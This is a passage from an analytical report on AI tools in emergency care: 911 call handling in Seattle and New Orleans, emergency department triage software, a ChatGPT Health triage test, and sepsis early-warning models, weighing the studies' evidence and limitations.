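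The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, was more concerned about what happens after the transfer. When he pointed out that the city could not know whether Hogan's wait was unusual, Scoggins replied that AMR was responsible for tracking such calls and that they were "now out of our system." Kettle wanted the city to track the waits and consider setting time limits for them. The city would need AMR's agreement, because the company had signed a new five-year contract the year before. AMR settled the Hogan lawsuit during the summer.

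Kettle's emphasis seems right. Dispatchers need to know what usually follows their decisions to make good ones, but Seattle's dispatchers send people to a service whose ambulance wait times their department does not measure.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI. The university had released no results by November, according to NewsBreak. NewsBreak also reports that the mayor's office had promised to update the public in early 2027 on all the city's AI uses.

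### New Orleans: an automated answer to crash calls

In New Orleans, a rush-hour crash can bring in hundreds of 911 calls about the same event, and someone calling about a heart attack has to wait behind them. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 center, was also about 40% short of staff by its director's estimate. In autumn 2023, it began using Carbyne's software to deal with the repeat calls.

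The agency sets out the procedure in OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026):

1. Someone reports a crash, and the agency notifies responders.
2. Another 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of that crash while every call-taker is busy.
3. An automated voice tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.
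4. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.
5. After a "yes", the voice tells the caller that the agency knows about the crash. Anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line, and others may hang up.
6. The agency logs and records the call as usual, so that detectives can find witnesses later.

Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprinted local newspaper story, leaves out the condition that the AI answers only when every call-taker is busy. This matters because, without that condition, the automated voice would replace a person who was free to answer, rather than just sparing callers a wait.

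A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers nearly 13 hectares, which in a dense neighbourhood can easily contain an unrelated emergency. Someone calling about a heart attack inside the circle has to answer one question before going back to waiting. This delays them by a few seconds if they keep their place in the queue, but the agency does not specify in its account whether they do.

A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. A caller might have seen a second collision, or know that a trapped driver has stopped breathing, and hang up on hearing that the agency already knows about the crash. No call-taker approves this or sees it happen, so the caller has to decide whether their information is new without knowing what the agency has already heard. The agency says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but its explainer doesn't include the results.

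The figure for the benefit also comes from the agency, whose director, Karl Fasold, estimates the saving at two hours or more of call-takers' time a day.

### The Bourbon Street attack

On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold told the newspaper that the AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a person. The system listed the event as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

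This is hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which applies only after someone has reported a crash. Perhaps a police officer had already logged the collision, there had been another crash nearby, or the agency used a looser rule at the time. The article does not explain the discrepancy or establish whether the AI or a person chose the label.

Hit-and-run was a reasonable first guess. A call-taker who heard that a truck had struck pedestrians and kept going might well have chosen it too. The article mentions no delay in sending help, and the AI passed both callers on, as it was meant to.

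A wrong label would be more worrying if it lasted longer than twenty seconds, which leaves little time for it to affect other calls. Once an attack is in the system as a crash, the next callers from nearby may be asked whether they are calling about an accident. Many would say "yes", and some would hang up without mentioning that the driver had a gun. A filter for repeat calls depends on the first report being broadly right, and it can screen out the people who would have corrected it. An obvious safeguard would be to switch the filter off when calls about one crash arrive unusually fast or when any caller mentions a weapon, although the first condition would also disable it during some of the surges it exists to handle.

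### A false headline and its correction

On 6 August 2026, the Shreveport Times ran the headline "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human." Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* reported that outlets including the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories. Worried residents called council members and the mayor's office. The Shreveport Times later corrected its story.

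The agency complained that the reporter had never contacted it, and the headline was wrong. But the tool had been in use for nearly three years by then, and residents would have been harder to alarm if they had known about it. The agency published its step-by-step explainer in response to the article.

Fasold told Axios that if an AI mishandled a 911 call, someone could die, and "we're never going to take that chance." His written statement, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, rules out using the tool for other kinds of 911 call only "until and unless we can ensure its functionality." The agency has fewer doubts about 311, the city's non-emergency number, where it plans to have an AI agent answer calls. About half of those calls are simple requests for information, and a mistake usually causes only inconvenience.

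### The two cities compared

| | Seattle | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | All medical 911 calls | Calls from within 200 metres of a reported crash, when every call-taker is busy |
| What the software does | Suggests a transfer to the nurse line | Talks to the caller and may tell them they can hang up |
| Default | The dispatcher handles the call as usual | The call goes to a person |
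| Human check | A dispatcher accepts or ignores each prompt | None before a caller who says "yes" hangs up; audits afterwards |
| Disclosure | No notice to callers; public only through press reports in 2026 | No explicit notice to callers; public explainer in August 2026 |
| Records | Recorded calls; no tracking of waits for nurse-ordered ambulances | Logged and recorded calls |

The New Orleans software has more independence because it can handle a call from start to finish, but anyone can read the six steps and work out when it will act and what could go wrong. In Seattle, a trained person is on every call, but nobody outside the department and Corti can describe what triggers a prompt. Having a person on the call has not made the Seattle system more transparent, and it may have made disclosure seem less necessary.

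An audio recording of a New Orleans call captures everything the software did, because the software acts by speaking, but a recording of a Seattle call misses the messages the software puts on a screen. A family that obtained the Seattle audio could hear the dispatcher transfer their relative but could not tell whether a prompt appeared first. They would need a log of prompts like the one kept in the Copenhagen trial, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether Seattle keeps one.

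New Orleans has the better design, partly because it took on an easier task. A caller can usually say in one word whether they are reporting a known crash. Seattle's task involves deciding whether a patient can safely wait, a medical judgment that no simple rule would cover. Seattle could still publish the number of prompts, the share that dispatchers follow and what happens to the callers.

### How many 911 centers use AI

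Carey reported in December 2026 that 42% of centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents said that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Intrado (2026), a company that sells 911 technology, claimed in June that nearly half of 911 professionals already used AI. The two figures are not directly comparable because Carey's refers to centers and Intrado's to individual professionals. Intrado's figure also does not show how many professionals use AI on live emergency calls.

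Other agencies in Washington state have mostly begun with routine tasks. Snohomish and Kitsap counties use AI agents on their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish's agent had handled more than 220,000 calls by June 2026, according to The Next Web. Snohomish also uses an AI assistant on emergency calls.

Intrado also states that no AI system may dispatch resources, close an incident or make any other real-world decision without explicit human authorisation. New Orleans is at least a partial exception. Its software does not dispatch anyone or close an incident, but it tells some 911 callers that they may hang up. People approved the rule for this in advance rather than approving each call.

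### Telling callers

Fasold and two computer scientists at Tulane University knew of no city policy on AI in emergency response in New Orleans, and there is little national policy. The European Union, by contrast, classifies software that triages emergency calls as high-risk. For now, American agencies largely decide for themselves what to tell callers.

Urgency is a good reason not to mention the software to someone whose relative has collapsed, but a much weaker one when the dispatcher has just decided that the problem is minor and is about to transfer the caller to a nurse. It takes about five seconds to say, "Our software suggested this transfer, and you should call back if you get worse." The advice to call back may be more useful than the disclosure, and the department could add it even when no software was involved.

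Some callers would then distrust a good referral and insist on an ambulance. That is a drawback, but people who feel very ill are probably more likely to insist, so their objections would give the dispatcher some useful information. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that a person wrongly routed out of the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened."

Offering callers a choice is harder. Paramedics can wait for a patient's agreement before using their app, but the call software analyses the conversation from the start, and asking permission first would delay every caller, including those in cardiac arrest. Calo points out that callers cannot realistically avoid the software, since there is no other number for a medical emergency. This strengthens the case for a public notice and a proper review before the software goes live.

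Callers in New Orleans can usually tell that the voice is not human, according to Government Technology, but the system does not tell them. Adding the word "automated" to its greeting would take less than a second. It might also help the system work, since callers who know they are talking to a machine have more reason to answer with a plain "yes" or "no".

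## Emergency departments: software that ranks patients by urgency

A nurse in an emergency department, unlike a 911 dispatcher, can see the patient and take their pulse, but still decides quickly who can wait. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, triaging each of 145 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five.

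Some hospitals now use software to give nurses a second opinion on how urgently a patient needs care. People at home can get similar advice from a chatbot, but no nurse checks it.

### How a nurse chooses one of five levels

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). Level 1 is for patients who need lifesaving treatment at once, and level 2 is for others at high risk. A nurse sorts everyone else by how many kinds of resource they will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.

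Vital signs are the only objective data in the index, and the rest is the nurse's judgement. Patients at levels 1 and 2 get care within minutes, and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate fast track (ACEP Now, 2023). Patients at level 3, who make up 50 to 70% of the total, have long waits and an uncertain course.

Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. They compared each patient's triage level with the treatment that followed. If a level 3 patient later needed a ventilator, for example, the nurse had under-triaged them. If the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource, the nurse had over-triaged them. By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%.

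The standard is harsh because it relies on hindsight. A patient whose alarming symptoms prove harmless after one blood test counts as over-triaged, even if any careful nurse would have ranked the patient high. The rates also depend heavily on the definition. The SINEH study judged the levels by whether patients went on to a critical care unit, and by that measure the ESI over-triaged 65.5% of patients.

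The 3.3% is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Among those who needed critical treatment, nurses had placed only 65.9% at levels 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 and patients with septic shock at level 3. The published figures also imply that only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 needed critical treatment, so moving more patients up to those levels would have produced many more false alarms.

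In the same study, nurses under-triaged 60.9% of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour, but they placed most of these at level 2, still near the front of the queue. The more serious failures were the 14.1% placed at level 3 or below.

Some of the mistakes look preventable. Nurses had under-triaged some level 3 patients who needed certain critical drugs, and about half of these patients received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Over half of those given dextrose were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, diabetes drugs that can cause low blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging patients on these drugs, which would not require machine learning. Their results do not cover the ESI's fifth version, which came out in 2023 with clearer instructions.

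### What TriageGO shows the nurse

TriageGO, which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed, gives the nurse a recommended level and the reasons for it. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. The software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems, and whether they came by ambulance or some other way. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

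- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery, within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds on the screen the nurse is already using. The nurse is in the loop because they can assign that level or a different one.

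The reasons come from Shapley Additive Explanations, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it. The software then puts the result into plain language. Nurses therefore get far more explanation than Copenhagen's dispatchers did, and they are better able to use it. If the main reason is a very fast heart rate, for example, the nurse can see right away whether someone mistyped it.

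The reasons also help the nurse see what information the software lacks. The inputs do not include how ill the patient looks or how they have changed in the last ten minutes. Overriding the software is much better justified when the nurse adds information, such as that the patient has turned grey, than when the nurse only weighs the same heart rate differently.

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and TriageGO can give a patient different levels without either being wrong. ESI levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources a patient is expected to need, while TriageGO's depend on the chance of admission. A patient who needs a blood test and a scan but will almost certainly go home belongs at level 3 under the ESI but might get level 4 from TriageGO.

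### Results at three emergency departments

Levin and colleagues studied three emergency departments in one health system. The departments adopted the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the study compared the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after, for about 171,000 visits in total. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Danaher Diagnostics, part of the company that now owns TriageGO.

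| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (by subtraction) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the software, after adjusting for other differences. These figures cover patients' total time in the department, so they do not show how much of the saving came from shorter waits. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits, which the researchers attribute to the extra capacity.

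That increase makes the result harder to interpret. There were 12,366 more patients at levels 4 and 5 than before, and about 7,800 more patients overall. If all the extra patients had minor complaints, they would account for nearly two-thirds of the rise without any change in how nurses ranked patients. There was also no comparison group, and the 180-day window meant comparing different halves of the year. The staggered start and the adjustment help, but the saving is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

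A shift towards lower urgency levels is good only if the patients really were less urgent. Some of it could count as under-triage by Sax and colleagues' definition, which includes any level 4 patient who uses more than one kind of resource. Somewhat reassuringly, JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a repost of a news report on the original evaluation, says that nurses with the tool were more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care. Levin and colleagues' efficiency figures do not include the change in under-triage, which is needed to judge safety, or the share of recommendations that nurses rejected. Without that share, it is hard to tell whether the nurses were checking the software or just accepting its answer.

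The hospital has a financial reason to keep the tool. The paper's hospital-management estimate shows the operating margin rising by $12.6 million, though a second method gave a gain of only $0.9 million. Neither estimate includes the value of a correct override.

### Who is right when nurse and software disagree

To find out whether nurses or the software judge urgency better, a hospital would have to record each nurse's own choice before showing the recommendation, then follow the patients on whom the two differed. The override rate alone would not answer this question. Even the comparison would be imperfect, because the urgency level a patient is given affects the outcome. If a nurse moves a patient up and early treatment keeps them out of intensive care, the records may make it look as if the nurse overestimated the urgency.

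In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025), nurses at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, predicted at triage whether each patient would need admission, and the researchers compared their predictions with those of a machine-learning model. The study covered seven hospitals, more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. According to epocrates, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The model also correctly predicted more of the admissions (70.8% against 64.8%).

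The model was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the nurse. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. If they disagreed on 20% of patients, a figure chosen for illustration, and both accuracy rates cover the same patients, then the disagreements in which the model was right would make up about 11.9% of all patients, and those in which the nurse was right about 8.1%. The nurse would have been right in about two of every five disagreements, so always following the model's answer would improve accuracy modestly but still overrule many correct nurses.

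Ideally, the nurse would know which two in five, but adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone, which suggests that their overrides would not have helped much on average. This finding applies to predicting admission, though, not to deciding who needs a doctor first. A frail patient with a slow infection may be certain to need admission but able to wait an hour, while someone with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment immediately and go home the same day.

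UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts uses KATE, a similar tool that recommends an ESI level and also checks for signs of early sepsis. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, UMass Memorial's emergency medicine director, describes nurses' worries about errors and liability. Managers assured the nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the software. This promise is sensible because nurses who expect blame whenever they override the software will soon stop overriding it.

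Shanahan also recalls a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later, the patient had a seizure, and Shanahan says the staff were "definitely sold at that point." One case is a poor reason to trust KATE, especially since staff are much more likely to remember an override followed by a seizure than one after which the patient went home without incident.

He says the accuracy of ESI levels at UMass rose from around 55% to between 65% and 70%. The article does not give the standard used to judge accuracy. If it was agreement with KATE, the rise would show only that nurses had begun to follow it. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* cites better evidence for the model itself, a validation study in which its accuracy was 27% higher than the average nurse's. As of 2023, however, nobody had published a study of KATE's effect on patients.

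The seizure suggests a simple safeguard. Patients who wait can be checked again, which is rarely possible on an emergency call. When the software recommends a more urgent level than the nurse assigns, the department could repeat the vital signs after 15 minutes. The nurse would still make the decision, and the patient would be rechecked while it could still help.

### Differences between groups of patients

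Sax and colleagues found that nurses under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs and other factors, the risk of under-triage was still 18.5% higher for Black patients. It was 41% higher for Black men than for White women. Young people and patients from poorer neighbourhoods also had a higher risk.

Software could narrow these gaps, because it treats patients with the same inputs the same way, and race is not among the inputs that Levin and colleagues list. But it learns from past outcomes, including admission, which is partly a doctor's decision. If doctors used to admit one group too rarely, the software will learn to rank that group too low. It also has less information about patients who have no medical record at the hospital. In the Kaiser study, patients who did not belong to its health plan already had a 15% higher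 risk of under-triage. Levin and colleagues' efficiency results combine all patients, so they cannot show whether TriageGO narrowed or widened these gaps.

### Triage advice from a chatbot

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 22 symptom checkers, programs that ask about symptoms and advise whether to seek care. They were no more accurate in 2020 than in 2015. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies. Missing an emergency is the worse mistake when no clinician is checking, because the patient may stay at home, whereas a patient ranked too low by a nurse is still waiting near medical staff.

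People now also ask general chatbots and their health versions these questions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 60 cases, and three physicians agreed on the right advice for each, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Each case had 16 versions, making 960 conversations in total. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as someone playing down the symptoms.

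The chatbot under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%). In each example the researchers published, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also referred 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor or hospital.

The "half of emergencies" in the headlines came from just two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After reviewers questioned this, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, and the chatbot got every one right:

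| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Over all six conditions, the rate is 17%, but that is not the true rate either, since it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. The table shows that the chatbot recognised obvious emergencies but failed on an illness that was still getting worse. In ketoacidosis, the test results made its advice less safe, apparently because some normal values led it to treat the case as less urgent.

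The chatbot's explanations did little to protect patients. In one ketoacidosis case, it correctly named the condition, noted that the patient was alert and keeping fluids down, and still advised waiting for an appointment. A nurse would have spotted the contradiction because ketoacidosis calls for emergency care, but a patient unfamiliar with the condition would probably have found the answer thorough.

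Race and gender made no statistically significant difference. But the estimate for race is so imprecise that the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anything from half to more than seven times those for White patients. Remarks that played down or exaggerated the problem had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without one.

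The test also covered the banner that directs people in a suicidal crisis to a helpline. The counts suggest that the banner appeared unpredictably, which is a serious flaw in a safety feature. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 responses to the others. All 16 came from a single case, and when the researchers added normal-looking medical data to that case, the banner never appeared. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls these alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk," though the rates for the two groups were similar.

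### Does the test reflect real use?

The prompts were unlike most messages from a worried person at home. They limited the chatbot to the information given, required it to pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. One version of the asthma case included a blood carbon dioxide level, which few people at home would know. In the published peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy information should make the task easier, so real-life performance was unlikely to be better. That is plausible but untested, and in a real conversation the chatbot could also ask for missing information.

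In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. With the original prompts, 17% of the models' responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases under-triaged the patient, all of them on the symptoms-only version of the asthma case. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and allowed free answers, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a letter as the answer, the rate was 21%.

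Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had advised the patient to get care the same day, which the four-letter scale has no option for, so these answers don't show that natural conversation makes chatbots more dangerous. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, one model recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered in its own words, but in none of 25 when it had to pick a letter. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in use. Its repeated failure on asthma is still concerning, especially as other models had trouble with the same case.

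OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment," as Healthcare Brew (2026) reports. This does not answer the finding, because deciding how soon to see a doctor is neither diagnosis nor treatment. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that OpenAI has itself announced that the tool is designed to advise on how urgently to seek follow-up. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that emergency referral is a theme of HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health advice. A better defence is that the tool has probably changed since January, but only a new test could confirm this.

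With no clinician present, only the patient can override the advice, so they need to know when to go to hospital despite it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free answers to the emergency cases tied the advice to something the patient should check or report. For someone with asthma, an instruction to go to hospital at once if they can no longer finish a sentence is more useful than a paragraph on why they seem stable. Such an instruction works only if the patient, or someone with them, keeps checking.

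## Hospital wards: early warnings of sepsis

Hospital patients can become critically ill over several hours without anyone noticing. One of the main causes is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages the organs. Estimates of its yearly death toll range from about 11 million in 2017, cited in *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock*, to 21.4 million in 2021, cited in *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*.

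Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but it can be hard to recognise because its signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, can have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that mortality rises by 4% for each hour that treatment is delayed. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that 7 to 12% of septic patients died in hospital at the four American health systems they studied. If 10% is typical and the 4% is a relative rise, an hour's delay would lead to about four more deaths per 1,000 septic patients, and a check that delays treatment by 15 minutes would lead to about one.

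Even that estimate may be too high, because patients treated late often differ in other ways from those treated early. A nurse, unlike a dispatcher in Copenhagen, therefore has time to read the chart and examine the patient before treatment starts. Under the condition given earlier, this check is well worth the delay, as long as the reviewer rarely dismisses a true alert.

### From chart to alert

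One of the most widely used sepsis models comes from Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records. Every 15 minutes, it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The current version uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts.

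A system that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, or 48,000 a day in a hospital with 500 patients, and each score can trigger a false alert.

The chart also records what doctors already suspect. A doctor who is worried about an infection orders a blood culture or antibiotics, and a model that counts those orders will raise the patient's score. The resulting alert gives the doctor no new information, but it still counts as a success in a test on old records.

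### Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was proprietary, so hospitals relied heavily on Epic's own accuracy figures.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. They measured discrimination, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Hospital Pharmacy Europe mistakenly presents these numbers as the share of sepsis cases the model identified. The real share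 was 33%.

The number of alerts per true case follows from the study's counts. For every 1,000 hospitalisations:

- About 66 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of them.
- The other 934 did not have sepsis, and the model flagged 159 of them.
- That makes 181 flagged patients for 22 true cases, or about eight for each one.

Many of those 22 patients were already getting antibiotics. Only about five had sepsis and an alert but did not get timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert might have helped. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports 109 patients per case, presumably counting only sepsis that began within a few hours of the alert.

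Epic's and Michigan's figures differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called these imprecise in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, although he accepted that the company's analysis was correct on its own terms. But billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, which a hospital buying a warning system needs to know.

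The model also depended heavily on doctors' suspicions. It used antibiotics as a predictor. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% when it had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it had only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The same commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This looks like alert fatigue, though staff can also reasonably ignore an alert that repeats what they already know.

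Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's discrimination ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The model did worse in the hospitals that most need a warning system. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it performed less well where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

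### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a formula with fixed weights, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic also trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, based on failing organs and a suspected infection, instead of billing codes.

Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

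| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged patients per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

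The new version did better than the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, blood culture or lactate test (a blood test used to detect sepsis), so it depends less on what doctors already suspect. Results from the old version are therefore a poor guide to the new one. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the old version, while 731 hospitals were using the new one.

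But at Michigan, there were still about eight flagged patients for every true case, as in 2021. The model now finds more of the cases, but staff still have to check as many people for each one. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.)

The alert thresholds are perhaps the most useful result for a hospital. A score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients with sepsis or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

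The last row of the table makes the 60% look less impressive. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to between 42% and 54%. These patients were ill almost from arrival, and staff may well have spotted many of them without software.

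Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold as a separate alert, and found 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

### TREWS and the problem of prompt responses

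Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss its alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria.

In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS, which had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the other flagged patients. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

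Nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response, so the study does not establish that TREWS cut deaths by almost a fifth. The commentary quoted above comes close to drawing that conclusion when it calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives a simple example of the problem. An overstretched team may take hours to respond to an alert, and it may also give worse care in every other way.

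A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that confirming an alert promptly does nothing for the patient. Half of the patients are on well-staffed shifts, where 14% die, and half are on overstretched shifts, where 18% die. Staff promptly confirm three-quarters of the alerts on the well-staffed shifts and a quarter on the overstretched ones. Prompt confirmation will then appear to save lives, because 15% of the patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed will die, compared with 17% of the others.

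Adjustment can remove this gap only if the records contain what caused it. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity, but a chart may not show how busy the ward was. The bias could also run the other way, since clinicians probably respond fastest to the patients who look worst, and those patients are more likely to die. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rated the study at serious risk of bias for these reasons.

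Even with better adjustment, the study could not show the effect of TREWS itself, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation. To measure the effect of TREWS, researchers would have to compare patients in hospitals or wards that use the alerts with similar patients in those that do not.

### What trials have found

The largest trial to make that comparison tested a much simpler system. SCREEN, published in JAMA in 2025, covered 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert used a fixed rule, qSOFA, and went off if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state.

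All the wards began with the alerts hidden, then switched them on group by group in a random order. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alerts went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and a nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge them. They acknowledged alerts for over 70% of patients who had one, compared with 13% of alerts acknowledged at the hospital system using Epic's model.

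According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, 3.2% of patients in the group with alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without. After adjustment, the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 7 to 23%).

These two results can both be right. Most of the patients with alerts came later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was on the wards. Of the patients with alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those without, and more had weakened immune systems. Without the alerts, this group would probably have had a higher death rate, so equal death rates could conceal a benefit. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, and a different statistical model might show a smaller benefit. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) gives only the favourable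 result in its headline. Sensible Medicine complained that the trial's conclusion left out the unadjusted figure.

The alerts changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. After adjustment, patients in the alert group were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure. But they were more likely to need an emergency resuscitation team or new dialysis, and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. Some of these differences may be due to chance or the pandemic, but they are still a reason to count the harm from false alerts, which a study of accuracy alone would not measure.

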